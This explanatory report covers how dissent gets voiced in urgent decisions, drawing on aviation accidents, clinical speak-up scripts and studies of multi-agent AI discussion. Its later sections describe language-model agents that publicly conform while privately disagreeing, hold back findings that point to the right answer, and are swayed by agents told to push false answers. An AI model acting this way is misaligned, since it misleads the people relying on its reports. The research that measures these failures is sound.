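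Both kinds of help improved play. For expert players, flags provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, but less experienced players gained less from them. Players who saw the best move played worse on later moves, while those who saw only a flag played better. The researchers suggest that flags make people think harder, which takes time and effort, so an explicit recommendation may be better in an emergency if it is reliable.

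A dissent is usually much less reliable than a chess program, so it should not appear as an instruction. A bare flag gives too little information, so the decider must spend scarce seconds finding out what the dispute is about. The dissent line is a compromise that gives a reason and a next step but leaves the choice to the decider. The chess experiment did not test such a line, so the evidence for it is indirect. Experts who can work out the problem themselves may need only a flag.

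Stopping to read a dissent line does little harm in most cases. If reading it takes ten seconds and each minute of delay does 0.3 units of harm, the delay does 0.05 units of harm, and the line is worth reading if it prevents at least one 100-unit error in 2,000 cases. In a cardiac arrest, where each minute of delay might do 10 units of harm, it would have to prevent one in 60. The greater risk is that people stop reading the lines because most of them are wrong or trivial.

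One line of dissent per decision is a sensible limit, and the software should show it only if the dissent would change the action. If several dissents qualify, the software can show the one with the largest product of probability and harm and keep the others one tap away. For example, a 5% chance of 100 units of harm (5 units) should come before a 30% chance of 10 units (3 units).

When the space for a minority view is empty, the person deciding can't tell whether every adviser agreed or nobody asked for a second opinion. A short note such as "three assessments, one data source" would make this clear. It would also discourage people from treating agreement as proof, as the car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment tended to do.

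A close split needs a different display. When five advisers divide three to two, showing one side as the recommendation and the other as an objection exaggerates the majority's lead. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study gained nothing from seeing all five opinions in turn. The screen could instead show the two options side by side, with the one fact or assumption the advisers disagree on and the fastest way to check it.

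## Get people to speak up in seconds or minutes

A dissent line can only contain objections that someone has voiced, and people often keep theirs to themselves. They stay silent because contradicting a senior colleague may hurt them later, and because they fear being wrong. A junior doctor who speaks up whenever she sees a 20% chance of a dangerous mistake will usually be wrong and embarrassed, though about one warning in five will benefit a patient. People also stay silent because they believe someone else has checked. If everyone believes this, nobody checks, and the decider takes the silence for agreement.

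Anaesthetists who took part in simulated operations in Boston described similar obstacles. The ones they mentioned most often in *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) were uncertainty about the problem, stereotypes of others on the team, familiarity with the person, respect for experience and the repercussions they expected. Familiarity could also help them speak up, as could a second opinion. A quick word with a colleague nearby may therefore be enough to get someone to voice a doubt.

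### What the crew of Flight 173 said about fuel

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a jolt, and the light that should have confirmed the wheels were locked did not come on. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew looked into the problem and flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten people.

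The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the fuel supply in *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). The aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay in the air for roughly an hour. By 5:49 pm it had 5,000 pounds left, enough for about 23 minutes. The first officer had just asked about the fuel twice.

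The captain then told the flight engineer to plan on landing in 15 minutes with three or four thousand pounds of fuel left. But flying for 15 minutes would use 3,300 pounds, leaving 1,700. The flight engineer replied, "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." He didn't say how many minutes of fuel were left or ask the captain to land.

Later, when the aircraft was about five nautical miles from the airport with fuel for almost 14 minutes, he reported that they had about 3,000 pounds of fuel "and that's it". The captain answered with an instruction about the fuel pumps after touchdown, and the aircraft kept flying away from the airport. When the first officer told him they were losing an engine, the captain asked why. By the time the captain first asked for clearance to approach, an engine had stopped and the aircraft was about 19 miles out.

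The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to the crew's remarks. It also noted that a captain's stature can subtly pressure a crew to go along with him, and that he may take a first officer's silence as confirmation. The first officer gave a direct opinion only after the engine failed. United's manual already told crew members to inform the captain immediately of any departure from safe practice, so a written duty to speak up had not been enough.

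The NTSB left open whether the other two men had failed to make themselves heard or had not fully understood the danger. Assertiveness would have helped only in the first case. In the second, the crew needed someone to convert pounds of fuel into minutes, and apparently nobody had that job.

After the crash, the NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews in decisions and other crew members to be assertive. Both kinds of training became part of crew resource management, which teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. United started the first comprehensive programme in the US in 1981, and by the 1990s crew resource management training was standard around the world.

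### Scripts for a spoken challenge

Graded assertiveness means starting with a mild challenge and becoming more direct if it doesn't work. The mild start makes it less embarrassing to be wrong, and the later steps make the objection hard to mistake for a passing remark. One version, PACE, stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* recommends PACE for junior doctors who need to question a colleague.

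The table shows how the flight engineer could have used PACE when 5,000 pounds of fuel remained. The wording is illustrative, and the times assume 2.5 spoken words a second.

| Step | Possible wording | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "How long will our fuel last if we keep holding?" | 4 seconds |
| Alert | "Five thousand pounds lasts about 23 minutes. Waiting 15 more leaves us eight." | 5 seconds |
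| Challenge | "Captain, I'm not comfortable with this. We need to start the approach now." | 5 seconds |
| Emergency action | "I'm asking Portland for clearance to land." | 3 seconds |

All four steps take 17 seconds, plus time for the captain to reply. The crew had time to use the whole script and still land safely. At their speed of about 170 knots, they would have reached the airport, 18 nautical miles away, in six to seven minutes. Someone with only ten seconds left should start with the challenge. The last step also requires a rule agreed beforehand about when a junior may act without the senior's consent.

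Under the two-challenge rule, a team member whose first objection is ignored must voice the concern at least twice, according to *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule* from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The person being challenged must acknowledge the concern. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the team member goes to a supervisor and tells the whole team that they have asked for more input. AHRQ advises keeping the rule for situations with a high risk of harm, which also makes people less likely to treat a challenge as routine.

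The second challenge should add a reason or an action instead of just repeating the first. *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care* gives an example from Bihar, India, where mentors had taught nurses the rule. One mentor described nurses telling doctors that Lasix, a diuretic, would not prevent a woman's convulsions, and that she also needed nifedipine for her blood pressure. A doctor can answer such a challenge by agreeing to the treatment or explaining why it is wrong.

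CUS stands for concerned, uncomfortable and safety. The speaker says "I'm concerned" and gives the reason, then "I'm uncomfortable", and finally "This is a safety issue." AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* includes a ten-second example video of a nurse using all three steps during a birth. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* recommends teaching the key words to everyone in the organisation, because a listener who doesn't know them may hear "I'm uncomfortable" as an ordinary complaint.

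Some courses teach a five-step model instead: get the person's attention, express concern, state the problem, propose an action and reach a decision. *Does classroom-based crew resource management training have an effect on attitudes* describes a course that combined this model with the CUS phrases. The last two steps matter most when time is short. The flight engineer stated a problem but did not propose an action or get a decision.

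A hospital can have its teams practise one sequence that combines several of these scripts, so they have less to remember in an emergency. In *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training case for anaesthesia residents, the resident states the concern, the problem and a solution, repeats the concern if ignored, and then uses CUS or calls a supervisor.

### Challenging an AI recommendation

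These scripts assume that the person being challenged has their own reasons, but a decision-maker relying on software may answer a challenge by repeating its output. AHRQ's training material includes a similar exchange without any AI. A care aide objects to a regular meal for a resident who has just had a tooth out, and the kitchen worker replies that the menu card is marked "regular diet". He takes the tray back and consults his supervisor only when she adds that the nurse ordered soft food after the extraction.

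The challenger should therefore name something the software did not take into account and ask the decider for their own judgement. Suppose a doctor sees the low risk score of the grey, sweating man and tells the triage nurse to leave him in the queue. She could say:

> I'm concerned about his score. The software used only his pulse and temperature, and he's grey and sweating. Please look at him before he goes back to the queue.

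If the doctor answers, "But he's scored as low risk", the nurse has learned nothing new. She could continue, "I'm uncomfortable leaving him on that score. What do you think explains his colour?" If the doctor still doesn't engage, she could finish with, "This is a safety issue. I'm calling the senior doctor." The three steps take a little over 20 seconds.

If she doesn't know what the software used, she can ask, "Did it take his colour into account?" This is safer than guessing, because a wrong guess gives the doctor an easy reason to dismiss her. The script is an extrapolation from the simulation studies described next, which tested challenges to people, not to software.

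### Does training make people challenge a senior?

The Boston study was a randomised trial of a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. *Improving Faculty's Ability to Speak Up to Others in the Operating Room*, the trial record from Mass General Brigham, describes a workshop with conversational techniques, a script and role-play. In the simulated operation, a surgeon fell asleep, a nurse switched on a speakerphone at a bad moment and a colleague ordered the wrong treatment for an air bubble in a vein. The 35 anaesthetists who took the workshop before the simulation were not significantly more likely to speak up in any of these situations than the 36 who took it afterwards.

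The trial could have missed a useful effect. If half of the untrained anaesthetists spoke up, a trial of this size would more often than not fail to detect an increase to 70% among the trained ones. But the result is a reason to doubt that a single workshop makes a large difference to experienced doctors. Participants said that having a script helped them, yet teaching one produced no measurable gain. A script also does little to help someone who is unsure whether there is a problem.

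Training has had better results with residents, who are still learning their specialty. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that training improved how residents spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. Residents may have more room to improve than practising anaesthetists, or may adopt a new way of talking more readily. Neither result shows how long the effect of training lasts or how people behave on a real ward.

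ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) describes a study in which 31 pairs of nurses and residents faced eight unexpected events. The pairs who spoke up more performed better technically. But nobody assigned them to speak up, so people who know what they are doing may simply find it easier to object.

People who challenge a senior often do it indirectly. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, researchers ran 13 simulations in which an obstetrician deliberately made errors or behaved unprofessionally at five points. Junior team members relied mainly on indirect challenges, even though training usually teaches direct ones. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight residents faced a supervisor whose wrong decision endangered a mother and her baby. Their strategies included reporting only the clinical facts, much as the flight engineer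 reported the fuel, and presenting the facts in a way that might sway the supervisor.

Training deciders to recognise hints may therefore be worthwhile. When the captain asked for another 15 minutes, the first officer repeated, "Fifteen minutes?" The captain could have asked, "Are you worried about the fuel?" This would have taken two seconds and made it much easier for the first officer to object. These studies don't test whether this habit works, but it requires less courage from the junior person.

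### Assigned and sincere dissent

If nobody objects, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred option. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites evidence that this encourages discussion, but also that the role lacks authenticity and that the advocate risks losing the group's acceptance.

In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than those who faced someone assigned to play devil's advocate. One reason may be that people tend to argue less persuasively for views they don't hold.

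An appointed devil's advocate objects whether or not the group is right, so the objection itself is no evidence of a mistake. Only the content of their argument can change the decider's mind. A sincere dissenter could have agreed, so their objection is itself some evidence that the majority is wrong.

Disagreement that exists before a discussion can probably help too, but a team shouldn't rely on it because the findings conflict. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups solved hidden profiles more often when their members started with different preferences, even if none of them started with the right answer. Stasser and Titus had earlier found that such a split brought no significant improvement.

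Before assigning a devil's advocate, a leader with only a few minutes should collect people's assessments separately to see whether anyone already disagrees. If everyone agrees, a devil's advocate can still be useful for a decision that is dangerous and hard to reverse. Rotating the role makes it clearer that objecting is part of the job, which may reduce the social risk to the person doing it.

### AI that argues against the group

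An AI can play devil's advocate when people fear that dissent would hurt their careers. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this approach in a study of 350 people in 120 small groups. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, first alone and then after discussing the case and an AI model's prediction with their group. The researchers had trained this model on biased data, so it was especially unreliable for Black defendants with few previous offences.

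The devil's advocate, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, came in four versions. It argued against either the group's majority or the AI's prediction, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout the discussion. Only the version that argued against the AI's prediction throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was equivalent to at most about 7 percentage points and was barely significant (*p* = 0.047). With four versions tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

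None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, though reducing this is the main reason to want an advocate. The successful version helped mostly with the kinds of cases the AI had been trained on. Chiang and colleagues suggest that an advocate with information about the training data might be better at spotting other kinds of cases.

The successful version also lengthened discussions by about 200 words. Its groups were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups without an advocate did. Some participants ignored the program when it repeated itself. The model is old, and a current one would probably argue better, but that could also lead people to abandon a right answer.

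The version best suited to an emergency posted three criticisms, each under 20 words, at the start. People could read them in about 15 seconds, but the criticisms did not reliably improve accuracy.

### Passing on a junior's objection anonymously

An AI system can also pass on a real objection without revealing whose it is. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 people in South Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Their instructions led the seniors and the junior to prefer different options. The seniors could award the junior a bonus, so the junior had a reason not to annoy them.

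Every group held one 20-minute text discussion without AI and another with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this option, so they could not tell which of the AI's posts came from the junior.

The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

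| Discussion | Felt safe to disagree | Satisfied with outcome | Satisfied with process |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.25 | | 3.79 |
| AI counterarguments | 4.08 | 5.08 | 4.92 |
| Counterarguments and relayed messages | 3.17 | 3.25 | 2.92 |

The AI's counterarguments left the juniors more satisfied, and some said the atmosphere was more open because they weren't the only ones disagreeing. But when the AI relayed the juniors' own messages, they felt less safe and more marginalised, apparently because they watched the seniors dismiss their ideas. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Anonymity protected the juniors, but it also gave the seniors one less reason to take their objections seriously.

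Lee and colleagues describe the relay as increasing participation, but the evidence is mixed. Juniors sent about the same number of messages with it as without it. They typed more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI.

Groups chose the option the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of AI support improved decisions. It does suggest that someone with authority needs to respond to messages sent through an anonymous channel, or juniors may learn only that speaking up makes no difference.

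The relay was also too slow for an emergency. The AI posted once every eight messages, or about once every three minutes at the groups' pace, and juniors complained about the wait. Software could post an objection immediately, but the junior would still have to type it, which takes longer than the two seconds or so needed to say "I'm concerned about the dose."

### A one-minute round, most junior first

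When there is a minute to spare, a leader can ask everyone for their view instead of waiting for volunteers. With four advisers, the round could work like this:

1. The decider states the choice and how much time is left, in five seconds.
2. Starting with the most junior, each adviser has ten seconds to give an answer and one fact that supports it. Anyone who hasn't checked should admit it. Nobody replies yet.
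3. The decider speaks last and has 15 seconds to name the most important disagreement, then either orders a check or acts.

Having juniors speak first is meant to reduce conformity. Unlike most of the students in Asch's experiments, a junior who speaks first has not heard the others' answers, although they may already know what the seniors think. The protection weakens with each speaker, and the first answer can anchor the others. If everyone can write down or tap an answer before the round starts, this protects the whole team, and they can then concentrate on reasons when they speak.

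The evidence for the procedure is indirect, because none of these experiments tested a junior-first round. In the closest test of giving everybody a turn, Alsobay and colleagues used an AI facilitator that posted every 90 seconds. It drew out extra facts, but these did not lead to significantly better choices, and human facilitators didn't significantly improve decisions either. A team can ignore a fact that a round brings out, so the decider has to respond to the disagreement before acting.

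Speaking first is also risky for the junior person, who has the most to lose. A leader can make it easier by asking, "What's the strongest reason not to do this?" The junior person can then raise a problem without opposing anyone, although their answer is weaker evidence of a problem than an objection they volunteer.

If a wrong decision does 100 times as much harm as a minute's delay, then by the break-even rule a one-minute round is worthwhile when it prevents at least one error in 100 decisions. Before a thrombectomy, the team should hold the round while preparing the patient, so that it causes no delay. In a cardiac arrest, the team should start treatment at once, and the leader can ask one person by name whether they see a reason to change course.

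For less urgent decisions, the round takes so little time that it is worth trying despite the thin evidence. It makes most sense when the advisers have seen different things and the decider can still change the plan. If they have all read the same AI recommendation and know nothing else, the minute is better spent checking what information the AI used.

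## Keep AI agents from agreeing too soon

A single AI recommendation may come from several AI agents that conferred before reporting. An agent is one run of a language model, with its own instructions and sometimes its own data. Suppose five agents review the woman with chest pain, and only one reads the blood pressure in both arms. It answers "aortic tear", while the other four answer "heart attack". Discussion may save her life if it leads the four to change their answer. But if the one agent switches to "heart attack" instead, the doctor reads "heart attack, five out of five" and has no reason to check further.

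### What discussion adds to a vote

In the standard procedure, each agent first answers alone. In each discussion round, it reads the others' latest answers and may change its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the software reports the most common answer.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared this procedure with a plain vote on the first answers. Five copies of one small model answered seven sets of questions on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. The table shows the average share of correct answers when every agent could read all the others' answers.

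| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The plain vote had the best average, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. With Qwen, the vote's lead came from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, both scored about 73%. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of discussion did slightly better than the vote on medical exam questions, scoring 84.2% compared with 82.4%.

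Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence, whether the answer is right or wrong. The model works like an urn with three red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls rises to 67% with probability 0.6 and falls to 50% with probability 0.4, so on average it stays at 60%. Likewise, discussion can move a particular group towards the right answer or away from it, but on average it doesn't change an agent's chance of being right. The model assumes that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones.

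### When each agent holds part of the evidence

A vote on first answers helps little when most of them are wrong, as with the chest-pain patient. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a test with 65 hidden profiles for AI agents. In one, four agents choose where to send people during an evacuation. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, but only one knows that a dam upstream of the West City bridge is about to release water.

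Across 15 models, single agents that had all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time, while groups of agents that had to pool the same facts through discussion chose correctly 30.1% of the time. On the three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 agents attempted, 38.5% of people's answers were right after discussion, compared with 23.3% of the agents' answers.

The agents failed mainly because they didn't share the facts they had. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human groups often fail even after sharing all their facts.

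Longer discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 agents were right 11% of the time after 5 rounds, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20, though these figures come from only three tasks. Telling one agent in four to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. A hospital that wants one of its agents to play devil's advocate should test this with the model it uses.

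A short, structured exchange worked much better. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubt. Accuracy on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 80.0% for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### The critical withholding rate

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical model of when a minority that is right can win over the rest. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, and each of these is either right or wrong. In every round, the agent sees what several others stated in the round before. If the majority of those statements contradicts its private answer, it does one of two things:

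- With probability *c*, the withholding rate, it states the majority's answer. It then adopts that answer privately with probability *a*.
- Otherwise, it states its own answer. It then reconsiders with probability ρ multiplied by the share of visible statements that disagree with it. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability *r*.

An agent that agrees with the majority states its own answer, and may reconsider in the same way if it sees any dissent.

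Now suppose that almost every agent is wrong, so an agent that is right always faces a wrong majority. After one round, it contributes to the number of right agents in three ways:

1. It withholds with probability *c* and still holds the right answer privately with probability 1 − *a*. This contributes *c*(1 − *a*).
2. It speaks with probability 1 − *c*. Everyone it sees disagrees, so it switches to the wrong answer with probability ρ(1 − *r*). The contribution is (1 − *c*)(1 − ρ(1 − *r*)).
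3. If it speaks, its statement also wins over an average of ρ*r* wrong agents, which contributes (1 − *c*)ρ*r*.

Let γ = ρ(2*r* − 1). This is the net correction rate, the rate at which reconsidering makes wrong agents right minus the rate at which it makes right agents wrong. The three contributions then add up to the growth factor

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows if this is more than 1, which means that (1 − *c*)γ must be greater than *ca*. In other words, spoken dissent has to correct more agents than withholding loses. The two sides are equal at the critical withholding rate,

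*c\** = γ/(γ + *a*).

If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the threshold *c\** is about 0.55. The minority with the right answer grows by a factor of 1.27 a round at a withholding rate of 0.3, and shrinks to 0.83 of its size a round at 0.7. The actual change is a little slower because agents react to statements from the previous round, but the threshold is the same. Even at a rate of 0.3, the minority needs at least three rounds to double, so a group may stop and report the wrong answer while the minority is still growing.

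With γ still at 0.6, *c\** also varies with the adoption rate, rising to 0.86 if *a* is 0.1 and falling to 0.40 if *a* is 0.9. If withholding is above *c\**, discussion mostly reinforces the first vote, so the right answer survives if a large enough majority starts with it and dies out if only a small minority does.

### Honesty, cohesion and reasoning in nine models

Mansuri and colleagues tested these predictions on nine language models. In the main task, five agents formed a hiring panel that had to choose between two candidates. Their shared briefing contained three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. Between zero and three of the agents also had enough private findings to identify the stronger candidate, whom the full set of findings always favoured. In each of three rounds, every agent posted a recommendation and could reveal one private finding.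 A separate prompt asked each agent for a private answer that the others never saw.

Some panels had an instruction to be honest, which included the sentence "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Others had an instruction to value cohesion and defer to the emerging consensus, and a third set had neither. Agents withheld least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion instruction. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own *c\**, the less its final vote improved on its first. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on questions that required assembling an answer from several documents.

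The researchers recorded their predictions, then set the rate of withholding in four models to test whether it causes the loss. When the software replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When it used each agent's private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private.

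Models that reason at length before answering withheld less information than the others but adopted the majority's answer more readily, which lowered their *c\**. They stayed above *c\** even when told to be honest. They also tended to share findings that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the right one. Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion in all six models tested, though in one of them reasoning could only be reduced to its lowest setting.

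This is not a good reason to switch reasoning off everywhere, because the researchers fixed how many panel members started out right, so the comparison leaves out any benefit of reasoning to the first answers. A team could let its agents reason when they answer alone and test whether a lower reasoning setting helps during discussion, though Mansuri and colleagues did not try this combination.

The measured withholding rate also includes changes of mind prompted by new evidence, because it counts every time an agent stated the majority's answer after privately giving a different one in the previous round. In the reasoning models, the private answer had usually changed too. The predictive model also underestimates recoveries from a wrong first vote, because it doesn't allow newly revealed facts to change the outcome. It is therefore more useful for comparing settings than for predicting how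 often a particular team will be right.

### Private answers that differ from public ones

If agents only withheld their dissent, asking them privately at the end would reveal it. Some experiments find a large gap between agents' public and private views. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that agents from eight models conformed in public 64% to 94% of the time while privately disagreeing.

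Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite pattern. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them were told to keep asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked the other agents for their private answers. When no agent pushed the false answer, 0.6% of these agents ended up giving it privately. This rose to 44.8% with one agent pushing it and 60.5% with three.

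Someone reading the transcript would have underestimated how far the false answer had spread. With three agents pushing it, the others held it privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Those who still held the true answer openly rejected the false one in just 61.9% of their turns. An agent that keeps repeating a faulty sensor reading might have a similar effect by accident.

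These results may conflict because the kinds of pressure differ. A majority can make an agent state an answer it doesn't give in private, while a persistent minority can change the private answer too. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, a private question at the end reveals withholding (*c*) but not adoption (*a*). To detect adoption, the software must also have saved the agent's first answer.

Researchers disagree about whether the private answers count as beliefs. Mansuri and colleagues treat them only as measurements, and found that their estimate of *a* changed when one prompt asked for both answers. Huang and colleagues asked some agents again for their own view, to test whether they had merely been summarising the discussion. The agents kept 86.4% of their false answers, which suggests that most of these answers were more than summaries. This result doesn't show that a language model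 has beliefs in the sense that a person does.

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked AI agents questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After an agent answered, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. If the agent gave in, the researchers searched its internal activity for the original middle step, Spain in this example. That step ranked among the 100 strongest candidate words more often than an unrelated name did. The difference was 85 percentage points in one model, 22 and 24 points in two others, and only 3 points in the fourth.

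Ni and Zou do not call this belief. When they hid an agent's first answer from the agent, the middle step still appeared in all four models, so an agent can work out that step again from the question while stating something else. Voting with the internal readings was also no more accurate than voting with the stated answers. After one round of free discussion, the most common stated answer was right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 79% for the answer the readings favoured.

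When an agent's private answer differs from its public one, someone who has to decide quickly has a reason to look at the evidence again. That disagreement matters more to them than whether the agent believes its private answer. These experiments don't support trusting the private answer more than the public one.

### Four settings and what they cost in time

Suppose each agent takes five seconds to answer, and the software runs all five agents at once. The costs are then as follows.

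| Setting | Answers to generate | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, saved | 5 | 5 seconds |
| Each discussion round | 5 | 5 seconds |
| Private answers at the end | 5 | 5 seconds |
| Showing the split to the person | 0 | About 10 seconds to read |

If the software runs five agents one after another, a step that would take 5 seconds takes 25. If a model reasons for a minute before answering, each step takes a minute, so even two rounds may exceed the time budget.

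The software should save every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. Saving takes no noticeable time, and without a saved copy nobody can tell later whether a unanimous report began with disagreement. Each agent should usually be able to see its own first answer, too. When Ni and Zou hid that answer, one model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%, and two others also gave in more often. The fourth gave in less often, so this setting needs testing too.

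Showing the agents each other's first answers can help, but not always. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four agents whether to approve, block or review cases such as an unusual bank transfer. After the agents read vague comments that hinted at a wrong choice, accuracy fell by 13 to 48 percentage points across the nine models tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 78% to 61%, then returned to 78% when the agents saw each other's first answers. Most of the other models recovered too. However, most of the first answers in this test were right. In a hidden profile, most are wrong, so showing them to the agents could strengthen the wrong majority. It is safer to show them to the person deciding instead.

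**Limiting the rounds.** If all the agents have the same data, the evidence favours stopping after the first vote. If they have different data, the fastest remedy is to give every agent all the data, where privacy rules and the software allow. Otherwise, the agents can exchange facts and doubts in two rounds, as in Li and colleagues' protocol. The two rounds take ten seconds, and the final vote takes another five.

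Agents can converge within a few rounds, which makes long discussions risky. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 80% of the eventual shift to the false answer had happened by round 4. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested political questions for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 discussions, opinions ended up less varied than when the same agents worked alone, and roughly two-thirds of that loss had occurred by round 2. Three ways of prompting the agents to resist converging mostly delayed it by about a round. The agents used small models. Because the questions had no right answer, the experiment shows a loss of variety but can't show whether accuracy fell.

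After the last round, the software should ask each agent for its own answer and tell it that the other agents will not see the answer. This question should go in a separate prompt, because a model that has just stated an answer tends to repeat it. If an extra five seconds is too long, the software can send this prompt at the same time as the last public one, but the agents will then answer without seeing the final statements.

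**Pass the split on to the person.** The report should give the first count, the final public count, the private count if it differs, and any fact that changed an agent's answer. For the chest-pain patient, it could read:

> Four of the five agents diagnosed a heart attack at first, and all five did after discussion. The agent that changed its answer had suspected an aortic tear because blood pressure was unequal in the arms. No agent explained the difference in blood pressure.

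This shows the doctor that the agents agreed without settling a specific question. If four of the five agents had first favored a heart attack, and all five had agreed on a tear after reading the blood pressures, the change would deserve more trust because a checkable fact had caused it. A person who sees only the final count can't tell these cases apart.

Two discussion rounds, a final vote and a private question add 20 seconds after the first vote. If each minute of delay does 3 units of harm, these steps do 1 unit of harm per decision, so they are worthwhile if they prevent at least one 100-unit error in every 100 decisions. Preventing that many errors is plausible when the agents have different facts and unlikely when they are copies of one model reading the same file. If less than 20 seconds is available, the software should immediately report the first vote and how the agents split.

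## Settle in advance who prevails when time runs out

A team can hear every assessment and still be divided when time runs out. It needs to decide in advance whose assessment will then prevail, or what default action to take if nobody has decided. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on who spoke first or who is at the controls.

In some emergencies, even a short discussion uses up the time needed to act. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. At cruising height, the order comes about 35 seconds before the aircraft would meet. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, expects pilots to respond within five seconds. From level flight, a crew that does so and climbs at the required 1,500 feet a minute gains about 710 feet before the aircraft pass. A crew that first spends another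 15 seconds discussing the order gains only about 340 feet.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested, and he was also guiding a delayed Airbus from a second workstation. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him.

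BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
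| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out, "It says climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |
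| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The copilot had no official duties on this flight and was sitting behind the commander. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot and, in BFU's view, in command. The copilot recognised the conflict within three seconds and raised it again later. A firmer spoken challenge might have helped, but the crew also lacked a clear rule for what to do about the conflict.

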